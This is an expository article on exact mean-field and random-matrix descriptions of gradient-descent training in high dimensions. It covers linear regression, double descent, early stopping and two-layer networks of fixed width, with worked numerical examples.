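# Exact Training Dynamics of Deep Networks in High Dimensions: Mean-Field Descriptions of Gradient Descent

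## What an exact account of training is, and which sizes grow together

To train a neural network by gradient descent, a computer measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error fastest, makes that change and repeats the process. For most networks, nobody can calculate the result in advance. But for some simplified training problems with random, high-dimensional data, a short list of deterministic equations predicts the result of every step, including the error on examples outside the training set. These predictions become exact as certain sizes (the number of examples, the length of the inputs, sometimes the width of the network) grow towards infinity. Different theories let different sizes grow, even though several of them are called "mean-field".

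### The training problem

A feed-forward network with $L$ layers turns an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, into one output by alternating matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$f_W(x)=W_L^\top\,\sigma\big(W_{L-1}^\top\cdots\sigma(W_1^\top x)\big)$$

The first matrix $W_1$ has $d$ rows and $q$ columns, one column for each unit of the first hidden layer. The width of the network is $q$. The matrices between the first and the last are $q\times q$, and the last is a single column. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. A two-layer network has one hidden layer.

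Given $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the squared loss and the gradient-descent step are

$$\mathcal L(W)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f_W(x_i)\big)^2,\qquad W^{(t)}=W^{(t-1)}-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L\big(W^{(t-1)}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $W^{(t)}$, the weights after $t$ steps, is the $t$-th iterate. This is full-batch gradient descent, because every step uses all $n$ examples; stochastic gradient descent uses one example or a small batch at a time. The training error is the average squared error on the $n$ examples. The test error is the expected squared error on a new example from the same source, and the difference between the two is the generalization gap. Much of statistics describes the minimum of a loss and ignores the route to it. That does not work here, because the loss of a network is not convex and gradient descent may never come near the minimum.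 The theory has to follow the steps.

An exact prediction also needs an exact description of the data. The usual choice is to make every entry of every input an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. Han and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Gradient Descent Training Dynamics for Finite-Width Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, who proved a theorem of this kind for networks of any fixed depth, need less: independent entries with mean zero, variance one and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Their labels follow a single-index model,

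$$y_i=\varphi_*\big(\langle x_i,\mu_*\rangle\big)+\xi_i .$$

The label depends on the input only through its projection onto one hidden direction $\mu_*$. The link function $\varphi_*$ turns that projection into a noiseless label, and $\xi_i$ is noise. With $\varphi_*(z)=z$ this is linear regression. With $\varphi_*(z)=z^2$ it is phase retrieval, in which the sign of the projection is lost. A multi-index model has several hidden directions.

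Since $\mu_*$ consists of $d$ unknown numbers, some multiple of $d$ is the natural amount of data to consider. The proportional regime is the limit in which $n$ and $d$ both go to infinity while their ratio $\delta=n/d$ stays fixed. (Han and Imaizumi write $m$, $n$ and $\phi$ for $n$, $d$ and $\delta$.)

### Why training is predictable at all

If a hidden unit's weight vector $w$ has $d = 10{,}000$ entries drawn at random with variance $1/d$, each weight is about 0.01 in size and as likely to be negative as positive, so its value is unpredictable. The squared length of $w$ is the sum of the 10,000 squared weights, with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/d}$, about 0.014, so for practical purposes it is a known number.

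The quantities that matter about a network are sums of this sort. For a new Gaussian input $x$, $w\cdot x$ and $\mu_*\cdot x$ are jointly Gaussian, and their joint distribution depends only on $w\cdot w$, $w\cdot\mu_*$ and $\mu_*\cdot\mu_*$. Once the link function and the noise level are given, the test error of a network with that single unit therefore depends only on these three numbers.

It takes more work to show that such averages stay predictable after training has mixed the weights with the data. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, state the result for two-layer networks of fixed width like this. Let $W_i^{(s)}$ be the $i$-th row of the first-layer weights after $s$ steps. For any fixed number of steps $t$ and any reasonably smooth function $\psi$,

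$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\psi\big(\sqrt d\,W_i^{(0)},\dots,\sqrt d\,W_i^{(t)}\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E\,\psi\big(\Theta^{(0)},\dots,\Theta^{(t)}\big),$$

where $\Theta^{(0)},\dots,\Theta^{(t)}$ is a random path in only $q$ dimensions, and a computer can work out its distribution without simulating a large network. The path of any one row remains random. What the formula predicts is how the $d$ rows spread over the possible paths.

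"Exact" here means correct to leading order, so the gap between the true average and the predicted one goes to zero in probability as $n$ and $d$ grow. Montanari and Wang put the deviations at order $1/\sqrt d$. They also argue from heuristics and simulations, so far without a proof, that these small deviations can determine what the network learns over a number of steps that grows like $\log d$. For a fixed number of steps, the limit is already useful at modest sizes. In *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) trained a logistic regression with $d=1{,}024$ and $n=2{,}048$ in batches of ten, and the predicted training and test curves agreed well with the average of ten runs.

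### Spin glasses, and data used once

The method comes from the physics of spin glasses, magnets in which the couplings between atoms have random signs. *Dynamic Theory of the Spin-Glass Phase* (1981) gave exact averaged equations for how such a magnet relaxes when every spin interacts with every other. Sompolinsky and Zippelius (1982), in *Relaxational dynamics of the Edwards-Anderson model...*, reduced the dynamics in that case to one representative spin driven by noise whose statistics must be self-consistent. A teaching review by Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, shows why this works by adding one variable to a system of $N$. The new variable shifts each of the others by about $1/\sqrt N$, and all those shifts act back on it. Their combined effect is Gaussian noise plus a term that depends on the new variable's own past, and both depend on the rest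 of the system only through averages. Any of the variables could have been the one added, so the same equation describes them all. Physicists call this dynamical mean-field theory. When it is applied to training, the weights replace the spins and the random data replace the random couplings.

For two-layer networks the founding work is from 1995, by Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. A "student" network with $q$ hidden units learns from labels that a fixed "teacher" network with $k$ hidden units produces, and it uses each example once and then discards it. Let $w_i$ and $v_m$ be the weight vectors of student and teacher units, and let $a_i=w_i\cdot x$ and $b_m=v_m\cdot x$ be their projections of the current input. One training step is

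$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\frac{\eta}{d}\,g_i\,x,\qquad g_i=\sigma'(a_i)\Big[\sum_m\sigma(b_m)-\sum_j\sigma(a_j)\Big].$$

Taking the inner product of this update with $v_m$ gives the change in the overlap $R_{im}=w_i\cdot v_m$, and the overlaps $Q_{ij}=w_i\cdot w_j$ follow in the same way. Because $x$ is new, the projections are Gaussian, with covariances that are themselves overlaps. The average change in the overlaps is thus a function of the overlaps, and the equations close. With time $\alpha$ equal to the number of examples divided by $d$,

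$$\frac{dR_{im}}{d\alpha}=\eta\langle g_i b_m\rangle,\qquad \frac{dQ_{ij}}{d\alpha}=\eta\langle g_i a_j\rangle+\eta\langle g_j a_i\rangle+\eta^2\langle g_i g_j\rangle .$$

The last term appears because the squared length of $x$ is about $d$. For a student and a teacher with three hidden units each, fifteen numbers replace $3d$ weights.

Saad and Solla solved the equations for that case and found a test error that drops, stalls on a long plateau and then falls to zero. On the plateau, all student units have the same overlap with all teacher units, and the small-$\eta$ theory gives an error of 0.0203. Training stalls there because this state is an unstable fixed point of the equations. It escapes as small differences in the starting weights grow, until each student unit matches one teacher unit. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) later applied the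 same equations to students with more hidden units than the teacher, and reduced the equations to eight variables.

### Why reusing data is harder

Three years after Saad and Solla's paper, Coolen and Saad, in *Dynamics of Supervised Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, listed four conditions without which this method fails: a teacher that supplies the overlaps to track, a very large number of inputs, a finite number of hidden units, and a training set much larger than the number of updates. Training that reuses data violates the last condition.

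One step of full-batch gradient descent is enough to see the damage. Take a single hidden unit and write $g_i=(y_i-f(x_i))\,\sigma'(w^{(0)}\cdot x_i)$. After the step, the projection of a training input $x_k$ is

$$x_k\cdot w^{(1)}=x_k\cdot w^{(0)}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i\neq k}g_i\,x_i\cdot x_k+\frac{\eta}{n}\,g_k\,\lVert x_k\rVert^2 .$$

The sum over the other examples appears for any input, but the last term appears only because $x_k$ was in the training set. Since $\lVert x_k\rVert^2\approx d$, the last term is about $\eta g_k/\delta$, which does not shrink as $n$ and $d$ grow together. This term pushes the output on $x_k$ towards the label $y_k$, so the training error falls below the test error. It also depends nonlinearly on the label and the earlier output, so the projection is no longer Gaussian and a few overlaps no longer determine its distribution.

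In later steps, training on $x_k$ also affects the output at $x_k$ indirectly. The weight change from training on $x_k$ shifts the error on every other example by about $1/\sqrt d$, and through later updates those $n$ small shifts together change the output at $x_k$ by an amount of order one. An exact theory has to subtract or keep track of all these effects of earlier steps, using terms called memory corrections. The response function, which measures how much a small perturbation at one time changes the weights later, determines the size of these terms.

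Coolen and Saad showed the effect by simulating a single-layer network with 10,000 inputs and 5,000 examples, each used about a hundred times. The joint distribution of student and teacher projections was visibly distorted from the round cloud that a Gaussian would give, and in a different way for each of the two learning rules they tried. They credit Horner's 1992 work on networks with binary weights as the first rigorous study of such training. Proofs for the continuous weights of ordinary gradient methods came much later. Celentano and colleagues gave one in 2021 for gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, and *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022) derived the memory term for stochastic methods.

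The extra term has a factor of $1/\delta$, so the difficulty should fade when data are plentiful. Nishiyama and Imaizumi show that as $\delta$ goes to infinity, the response functions vanish and the equations reduce to those for data used once. With a fixed batch size and a very large data set, a batch rarely contains an example from an earlier one.

Using data once can be a realistic assumption. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) point out in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* that large language models are trained on most of their text only once or twice. But a theory that assumes fresh data cannot describe overfitting, because training and test error then coincide. Montanari and Wang also note that a single pass may need significantly more examples than repeated passes over the same data, so such a theory can overstate how much data learning requires.

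### Which sizes grow

| Theory | What grows | What stays fixed | Data | What the equations follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel | width $q$ | $n$, $d$, $L$ in the basic version | reused | the network's outputs, through a kernel that does not change |
| Infinite-width mean-field | width $q$ | $d$; usually two layers | fresh or reused | the distribution of hidden-unit weights |
| Tensor programs | width $q$ | $n$, $d$, $L$, number of steps | fresh or reused | the joint distribution of weights and activations across layers |
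| Saad and Solla | $d$, and the number of examples with it | $q$; two layers | fresh | overlaps between weight vectors |
| Proportional regime at fixed width | $n$ and $d$ | $q$ and $L$ | reused | representative weights and outputs, with memory |
| Deep linear networks of growing width | $n$, $d$ and $q$ | $L$ | reused | correlation and response functions |
| Nonlinear networks of growing width, as in Zhou and colleagues | $d$ and $q$ | two layers | fresh | the distribution of overlaps |

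Han and Imaizumi's theorem for nonlinear deep networks belongs in the fixed-width row. In its "proportional" regime, the sample size and the input dimension grow in proportion, while the width and the depth stay bounded.

Theories in which only the width grows differ in how far the weights move. Suppose the output of a two-layer network is the sum over its $q$ hidden units divided by $\sqrt q$. If every unit shifts by about $1/\sqrt q$ in a helpful direction, the $q$ contributions add up to a change of order one in the output. A very wide network can therefore fit its data while each weight vector barely moves, which is called lazy training. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$, and training amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel $K(x,x')=\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x')$ (Huang and Deng,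 2026, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*). A fixed kernel simplifies the mathematics but cannot describe a network that learns new features. Dividing by $q$ instead of $\sqrt q$, with a matching learning rate, makes the units move a distance of order one. In the resulting infinite-width mean-field theory, a partial differential equation governs the distribution of the units. At fixed width there is no choice between the two scalings, and the weights move substantially when learning rates are of order one.

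Han and Imaizumi defend fixed width by pointing to real networks. The image classifier ResNet-152 has a width of 2,048, inputs of about 150,000 numbers and 1.3 million training images, so width is by far the smallest of the three. Another prominent example, the language model GPT-3, is less convincing. They list a width of about 12,000 and an input dimension of up to 25 million, but 25 million is roughly the width times the number of tokens in the model's context. A transformer applies the same weights to each token separately, so its weight matrices multiply vectors whose length is close to the network's width. This supports the view of Zhou and colleagues, who consider the regime where width and input dimension grow together closer to practice.

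It is also harder to analyse. The number of overlaps grows with the square of the width, so Saad and Solla's short list becomes infinite. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives equations for networks with a quadratic activation, using some non-rigorous steps, and its authors believe that no finite set of summary numbers can replace these equations. Deep linear networks, which have no activation function, are easier to analyse, and Bordelon and Pehlevan treat them with the amount of data, input dimension and width all of comparable size.

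## Linear regression: training solved with random matrices and with mean-field equations

Linear regression is the simplest problem in which gradient descent reuses its data at every step, and a short formula gives the outcome of each step. The model has no hidden layer, so its output is $w\cdot x$. The labels are $y_i=x_i\cdot\mu_*+\xi_i$, where the noise $\xi_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The problem can be solved by using random matrix theory to compute the eigenvalues of the matrix that drives training, or by using dynamical mean-field theory to track one representative weight and one representative training example. Both methods give the same numbers, but only the mean-field method extends to networks that learn features.

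### Gradient descent as a filter

Let $X$ be the $n\times d$ matrix whose rows are the training inputs. The sample covariance matrix is $S=X^\top X/n$. For the weight error $h=\mu_*-w$, one gradient-descent step on the squared loss is

$$h^{(t)}=(I-\eta S)\,h^{(t-1)}-\frac{\eta}{n}X^\top\xi .$$

The matrix $S$ is the same at every step, so the eigenvectors of $S$ split the problem into $d$ separate ones. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ of an eigenvector is the average squared projection of the training inputs onto it. If training starts from $w=0$, the component of the weights along that eigenvector is

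$$w_\lambda^{(t)}=\big[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t\big]\,\hat w_\lambda ,$$

where $\hat w$ is the least-squares solution. The bracket acts as a filter. With $\eta=0.5$, a direction with $\lambda=2$ reaches its final value in a single step, while one with $\lambda=0.1$ has covered only 40% of the distance after ten. Training is stable as long as $\eta\lambda<2$ for every eigenvalue.

The filter matters because the slow directions are also the noisy ones. The noise in $\hat w_\lambda$ has variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$, which is large when $\lambda$ is small because the data barely vary in that direction and so provide little information about the weight.

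Suppose now that the inputs are standard Gaussian and $\mu_*$ has length 1. The eigenvectors of $S$ then point in random directions unrelated to $\mu_*$, and each carries about $1/d$ of the squared signal. Write $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for an average over the eigenvalues. Adding up the $d$ directions gives

$$\lVert h^{(t)}\rVert^2\;\to\;\big\langle(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}\big\rangle+\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}\Big\langle\frac{[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t]^2}{\lambda}\Big\rangle .$$

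The first average is the error from signal not yet learned, and the second is the error from noise fitted during training. The test error is the sum of these two averages plus $\sigma^2$, the variance of the noise in the new label.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law and one step by hand

All that remains is to find the eigenvalues. In the population every direction has variance 1, but a sample of comparable size to the dimension distorts this badly. Marchenko and Pastur proved in 1967 that the eigenvalues of $S$ settle into a fixed distribution with density

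$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\delta}{2\pi\lambda}\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\Big(1\pm\frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\Big)^2 .$$

With twice as many examples as dimensions, the eigenvalues run from 0.086 to 2.91. If $\delta<1$, a fraction $1-\delta$ of them are exactly zero, because $n$ examples cannot span $d$ directions.

A single training step needs only the first three moments of this distribution:

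$$\langle\lambda\rangle=1,\qquad \langle\lambda^2\rangle=1+\frac1\delta,\qquad \langle\lambda^3\rangle=1+\frac3\delta+\frac1{\delta^2}.$$

We can check the second moment directly, since it equals the sum of the squared entries of $S$ divided by $d$. The $d$ diagonal entries are close to 1 and together contribute 1. The roughly $d^2$ off-diagonal entries each have variance $1/n$ and together contribute $d/n=1/\delta$.

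Take $\delta=2$, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $\eta=0.5$, and start from zero weights. The moments are 1, 1.5 and 2.75. Before training, the test and training errors are both $1+0.25=1.25$. After one step, the unlearned signal is

$$\big\langle(1-0.5\lambda)^2\big\rangle=1-\langle\lambda\rangle+0.25\,\langle\lambda^2\rangle=1-1+0.375=0.375 ,$$

and the absorbed noise is

$$\frac{0.25}{2}\Big\langle\frac{(0.5\lambda)^2}{\lambda}\Big\rangle=0.125\times0.25\times\langle\lambda\rangle=0.031 .$$

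The squared weight error is therefore 0.406, and the test error is $0.406+0.25=0.656$.

The training error is the average of $(x_i\cdot h+\xi_i)^2$ over the training set, with $h=(I-\eta S)\mu_*-\eta X^\top\xi/n$. Expanding the square leaves four terms that do not vanish:

- Unlearned signal, $\langle\lambda(1-0.5\lambda)^2\rangle=1-1.5+0.25\times2.75=0.1875$.
- Absorbed noise, $\eta^2(\sigma^2/\delta)\langle\lambda^2\rangle=0.25\times0.125\times1.5=0.0469$.
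- The correlation between absorbed noise and the noise in the labels, $-2\eta(\sigma^2/\delta)\langle\lambda\rangle=-0.125$.
- The label noise itself, $0.25$.

They add up to 0.359. The negative term is there because the weights have already begun to fit the noise in these particular labels.

Higher moments give the later steps. The weight error has its minimum at the eighth step:

| Steps | Squared weight error | Test error | Training error |
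|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.656 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.279 | 0.529 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.480 | 0.191 |
| 8 | 0.184 | 0.434 | 0.139 |
| no limit | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

### Deterministic equivalents, at one time and at two

Averages over eigenvalues are enough here because the inputs vary equally in all directions. Most data vary more in some directions than in others, so the eigenvectors matter too. The standard tool for this case is the resolvent, $(S+zI)^{-1}$, viewed as a function of the number $z$. It contains both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors of $S$, and any filter of $S$ can be written as an integral over resolvents.

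Like the weights of a network, a large random matrix stays unpredictable as a whole, but single numbers computed from it, such as a normalized trace or the product $a^\top(S+zI)^{-1}b$ with fixed vectors $a$ and $b$, settle down. Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, define a deterministic equivalent as a non-random matrix that yields the same numbers in the limit. If the population covariance is $\Sigma$, the equivalent for the resolvent is

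$$z(S+zI)^{-1}\simeq\kappa(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1},\qquad \kappa=z+\frac{\kappa}{\delta}\cdot\frac1d\operatorname{Tr}\big[\Sigma(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}\big].$$

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights, and $z$ is its strength. The formula shows that a limited sample raises the effective penalty from $z$ to $\kappa$. With equal variances and $\delta=0.5$, $\kappa$ approaches 1 as $z$ goes to zero, so the shortage of data shrinks the weights even without a penalty.

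The test error needs more than this. For gradient flow without label noise, the error beyond the noise floor is $\mu_*^\top e^{-tS}\,\Sigma\,e^{-tS}\mu_*$, and the two exponentials cannot be merged because $\Sigma$ and $S$ have different eigenvectors. The calculation therefore involves two resolvents with $\Sigma$ between them. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, derived the equivalent for this product:

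$$(S+z)^{-1}\Sigma\,(S+z')^{-1}\simeq\frac{\kappa\kappa'}{zz'}\cdot\frac{(\Sigma+\kappa)^{-1}\Sigma(\Sigma+\kappa')^{-1}}{1-\gamma},$$

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{\delta d}\operatorname{Tr}\big[\Sigma^2(\Sigma+\kappa)^{-1}(\Sigma+\kappa')^{-1}\big].$$

Multiplying two one-point equivalents would miss the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, because both resolvents contain the same random sample and their fluctuations are therefore correlated. For equal variances, $\delta=2$, and $z=z'=1$, the product is 0.315, while the correct value is 0.349. The one-point version is enough to compute the training error of gradient flow. The two-point version also applies to test inputs whose covariance differs from that of the training inputs.

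The same authors treat stochastic gradient descent, for which the training error $\hat R$ satisfies

$$\hat R(t)=\hat F(t)+\frac{\eta}{B}\int_0^t\hat K(t-s)\,\hat R(s)\,ds .$$

Here $\hat F$ is the curve without batch noise, $B$ is the batch size, and $\hat K$ measures how long noise from time $s$ persists. The noise is proportional to the current training error, so noise that raises the error also increases later noise, and training diverges if $\eta/B$ is too large. This part uses a Gaussian approximation that earlier work supports, and Atanasov and colleagues do not give a complete proof.

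Unequal variances also change how the error falls. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that when the variances decrease as a power of their rank, the test error is roughly the sum of a power of training time and a power of the number of examples. Researchers fit curves of the same form to the performance of large language models.

### The same run through correlation and response functions

The mean-field calculation never looks at eigenvalues. It follows two lists of numbers: the $d$ weight errors and the $n$ residuals $\Delta_i=y_i-w\cdot x_i$. Bordelon and Pehlevan use their argument of adding one variable twice, once for an input coordinate and once for a training example. In discrete time, and with each weight error multiplied by $\sqrt d$ so that it has a typical size of 1, a representative weight error and a representative residual obey

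$$h^{t+1}=h^t-\eta\sum_{s\le t}R_\Delta(t,s)\,h^s+\eta\,u^t,$$

$$\Delta^t=g^t+\xi-\frac{\eta}{\delta}\sum_{s<t}R_h(t,s)\,\Delta^s .$$

The variables $u$ and $g$ are Gaussian, with covariances $C_\Delta/\delta$ and $C_h$ respectively. Here $C_h(t,s)$ is the average product of the weight errors at steps $t$ and $s$, and $C_\Delta(t,s)$ is that of the residuals. At equal times, $C_h$ is the squared weight error and $C_\Delta$ is the training error.

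The response function $R_h(t,s)$ is the change in $h^t$ per unit added to the update after step $s$, and $R_\Delta(t,s)$ is the change in $\Delta^t$ per unit change in $g^s$. The sum over earlier residuals is the memory correction.

Here is the one-step example again. At the start $h^0$ has variance 1 and $\Delta^0=g^0+\xi$ has variance 1.25, so $u^0$ has variance $1.25/2=0.625$. The only response so far is $R_\Delta(0,0)=1$. Hence

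$$h^1=0.5\,h^0+0.5\,u^0,\qquad C_h(1,1)=0.25+0.25\times0.625=0.406 .$$

For the residual, $R_h(1,0)=1$ and $\eta/\delta=0.25$, which gives

$$\Delta^1=g^1+\xi-0.25\,(g^0+\xi)=g^1-0.25\,g^0+0.75\,\xi .$$

The covariance of $g^1$ and $g^0$ is $C_h(1,0)=0.5$. The variance of $\Delta^1$ is therefore $0.406-0.25+0.0625+0.1406=0.359$, as before. Without the memory correction, it would be $0.406+0.25=0.656$, which is the test error.

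The two methods agree because the response function encodes the eigenvalues. If the weights are perturbed, the fraction of the perturbation that remains after $k$ further steps, averaged over directions, is $\langle(1-\eta\lambda)^k\rangle$. In the example, this is 0.375 for $k=2$. The mean-field equations give the same value. Half of the perturbation remains after one step, and the memory correction $R_\Delta(2,1)=-0.25$ makes the fraction after two steps $0.5-0.5\times(0.5-0.25)=0.375$. Without the correction, the second step would halve the perturbation again, to 0.25. That would be right if all eigenvalues were equal to 1, so the correction accounts for their spread.

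For gradient flow the agreement holds exactly at all times. The Laplace transform of the response function, $\mathcal R(z)$, is the normalized trace of the resolvent. The mean-field equations reduce to

$$z\,\mathcal R=1-\frac{\mathcal R}{1+\mathcal R/\delta},$$

a quadratic equation, and Bordelon and Pehlevan read the Marchenko–Pastur law off its solution. Atanasov and colleagues extend the match to unequal variances. The transformed response function of the residuals equals $z/\kappa$, and the correlation function is what the two-point equivalent computes.

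Adding one variable at a time is a heuristic argument, but Han and Xu (2024) proved discrete-time equations of this kind, with error bounds at finite size, in *Gradient descent inference in empirical risk minimization*. Their theorem includes linear regression as a special case. It assumes that the inputs have independent entries with light tails, but it doesn't require Gaussian inputs or a convex loss. They also show how to estimate the test error at every step from the training data alone.

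### Long training, double descent and early stopping

As the number of steps grows, the filter lets through every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue. The squared weight error then approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta-1}\quad(\delta>1),\qquad\qquad 1-\delta+\frac{\sigma^2\delta}{1-\delta}\quad(\delta<1).$$

Both expressions diverge at $\delta=1$. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, the final test error is 1.0 for $\delta=0.5$, 2.6 for $\delta=0.9$, 2.75 for $\delta=1.1$ and 0.5 for $\delta=2$. Increasing the number of examples from half the number of dimensions to nine tenths of it therefore makes the fully trained model much worse. Near $\delta=1$ the model can only just fit all the training labels, and some eigenvalues are close to zero. The model fits the noise in those directions with very large weights. For a fixed data set, the test error rises to a peak at this interpolation threshold as the number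 of parameters grows, then falls a second time, which is why the phenomenon is called double descent. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute the whole peak to variance, the part of the error that depends on which sample was drawn. Averaging models trained on independent samples would remove the peak.

Stopping early helps for the same reason. Gradient descent learns the noisiest directions most slowly, so early in training it learns mostly signal. In the table above, the test error is 0.434 after eight steps, compared with 0.5 in the long run. Ridge regression with the best possible penalty, which here is $\sigma^2/\delta$, would reach 0.425, so stopping at the right time gives most of the improvement that penalty would.

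*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) derives exact formulas for any data and any learning rate schedule, along with sufficient conditions for early stopping to help. It also reports a common belief that the best stopping time should scale inversely with the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance, but this rule cannot hold near the threshold. At $\delta=1$ the smallest eigenvalue goes to zero, so the rule would make the best stopping time infinite, while the test error with noisy labels grows without limit.

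*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, July 2026) uses a mean-field analysis to recast double descent as a phase transition. It solves the dynamics of linear regression from any starting weights, with each example entering each update with a fixed probability. For $\delta>1$, the response to a small push dies away, and the final test error grows linearly with the total response over time, which diverges at $\delta=1$. For $\delta<1$, the response never falls below $1-\delta$, because gradient descent cannot move the weights in directions that no example covers. The weights therefore permanently keep part of their starting values, and the usual equilibrium relation between fluctuations and responses fails. Simulations with 1,000 examples match the predicted training and test errors, both during training and in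 the long run.

They also found that, close to the threshold, the final test error grows like $1/|1-1/\delta|$ and the time to reach it grows like $1/(1-1/\delta)^2$. Exactly at the threshold, the error keeps rising like $\sqrt t$. A ridge penalty keeps the peak finite, with a height that scales as one over the square root of the penalty. The slow-down is consistent with the Marchenko–Pastur law, whose smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about $(1-1/\delta)^2/4$ near the threshold.

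Li and Goldenfeld offer the permanent memory as an explanation of why large networks generalize well despite fitting their training data perfectly. The formulas support only part of this. For $\delta<1$ the final test error is

$$(1-\delta)\,\lVert w^{(0)}-\mu_*\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\delta}$$

for starting weights $w^{(0)}$ chosen independently of the data. As $\delta$ falls, the damage from noise disappears, but so does the learning. With a zero start and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the error drops from the peak to 1.0 at $\delta=0.5$ and then climbs back towards 1.25, the error of a model that always predicts zero. It never comes near the 0.5 of $\delta=2$. Isotropic linear regression therefore explains the peak, but not why very large networks often do better than small ones.

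Their account of stochastic training with a ridge penalty is also doubtful. They say it helps because training escapes sharp minima into flatter regions, but this loss has only one minimum. A simpler explanation is that leaving out examples weakens the data term but not the penalty, which raises the effective penalty.

### Random features, and what a filter cannot do

In plain linear regression, adding parameters means adding inputs, which changes the task. Random-feature models allow the number of parameters to vary while the inputs stay the same. They are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial values, so training changes only the $q$ output weights. In the linear version, the output is $v^\top F^\top x$ with a fixed random $d\times q$ matrix $F$, and without label noise the error of the effective weights $Fv$ follows $dh/dt=-FF^\top S\,h$ under gradient flow. The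 product $FF^\top S$ is not symmetric, and its eigenvalues no longer determine the test error, so the calculation needs the two-time correlation function even for isotropic inputs. Atanasov and colleagues apply their equivalents twice, averaging first over the data and then over the features. Without label noise, the test error of isotropic linear regression under gradient flow can only fall, but Bordelon and Pehlevan show that with random features it can rise during training. For $n=d/2$ and $q=0.4d$, their formula gives a final error three times that of predicting zero, while an unlimited number of features gives half the error of predicting zero. For a nonlinear activation, Liao and Mahoney replace the random features with an equivalent linear model, so the same tools apply.

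All these solutions require the matrix that drives training to stay constant. The data and the frozen first layer then fix a set of directions in advance, and a filter only sets how quickly the model learns each one. When the first layer also trains, its weights turn towards the hidden directions in the labels, and the features change with them. The driving matrix then depends on everything learned so far, so there is no single set of eigenvalues to filter, and the response to a push depends on when the push happens as well as how long ago it was. Correlation and response functions remain well defined, but with a nonlinear activation the equations for the representative weight and the representative example also become nonlinear.

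## Two-layer networks with a fixed number of neurons: the mean-field equations with memory

For a two-layer network of fixed width whose first layer is trained, the correlation and response functions obey a closed system of equations. This system has the same structure as the one for linear regression, except that each scalar becomes a vector or matrix of size $q$ and a nonlinear function replaces the residual.

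Take a network $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ whose output weights $a_j$ stay fixed while the first layer trains. Write $v_j=w_j\cdot x$ for the projections of an input onto the $q$ weight vectors, $v_*=\mu_*\cdot x$ for its projection onto the hidden direction, and $\xi$ for the label noise. With the squared loss, the gradient depends on each example through

$$F_j(v,v_*,\xi)=a_j\,\sigma'(v_j)\Big[\sum_k a_k\,\sigma(v_k)-\varphi_*(v_*)-\xi\Big].$$

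This is the pre-gradient, the back-propagated error at the first layer before multiplication by the input. One step of gradient descent is then

$$W^{(t+1)}=W^{(t)}-\frac{\eta}{n}\,X^\top F\big(XW^{(t)},X\mu_*,\xi\big),$$

where $F$ acts on each example separately. The step consists of a multiplication by $X$, a simple function, and a multiplication by $X^\top$. Everything below depends on that structure.

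### The equations

Montanari and Wang give a compact form of the system. In the notation used here, a representative example has projections $V^t$ and a representative row of the weight matrix, multiplied by $\sqrt d$, is $\Theta^t$. Both are vectors of length $q$, and with $F^s=F(V^s,V_*,\xi)$ they follow

$$V^t=G^t-\frac{\eta}{\delta}\sum_{s<t}R_\Theta(t,s)\,F^s,$$

$$\Theta^{t+1}=\Theta^t-\eta\sum_{s\le t}R_F(t,s)\,\Theta^s-\eta\,R_F(t,*)\,\Theta_*+\eta\,U^t .$$

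Here $G$ and $U$ are independent Gaussian processes. The covariance of $G$ is $C_\Theta$, that of $U$ is $C_F/\delta$, and the covariance of $G^t$ with $V_*$ is $\mathbb E[\Theta^t\Theta_*]$. The remaining conditions fix the kernels:

$$C_\Theta(t,s)=\mathbb E\big[\Theta^t\Theta^{s\top}\big],\qquad C_F(t,s)=\mathbb E\big[F^tF^{s\top}\big],$$

$$R_\Theta(t,s)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E\,\frac{\partial\Theta^t}{\partial U^s},\qquad R_F(t,s)=\mathbb E\,\frac{\partial F^t}{\partial G^s},\qquad R_F(t,*)=\mathbb E\,\frac{\partial F^t}{\partial V_*}.$$

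The kernels and the processes determine each other, but each kernel at a given step depends only on earlier steps. The equations can therefore be solved forward in time, and the solution is unique.

In the first equation, $G^t$ is distributed like the projections of a new input, and the sum is the memory correction. The test error is therefore an average over $G^t$, and the training error is an average over $V^t$.

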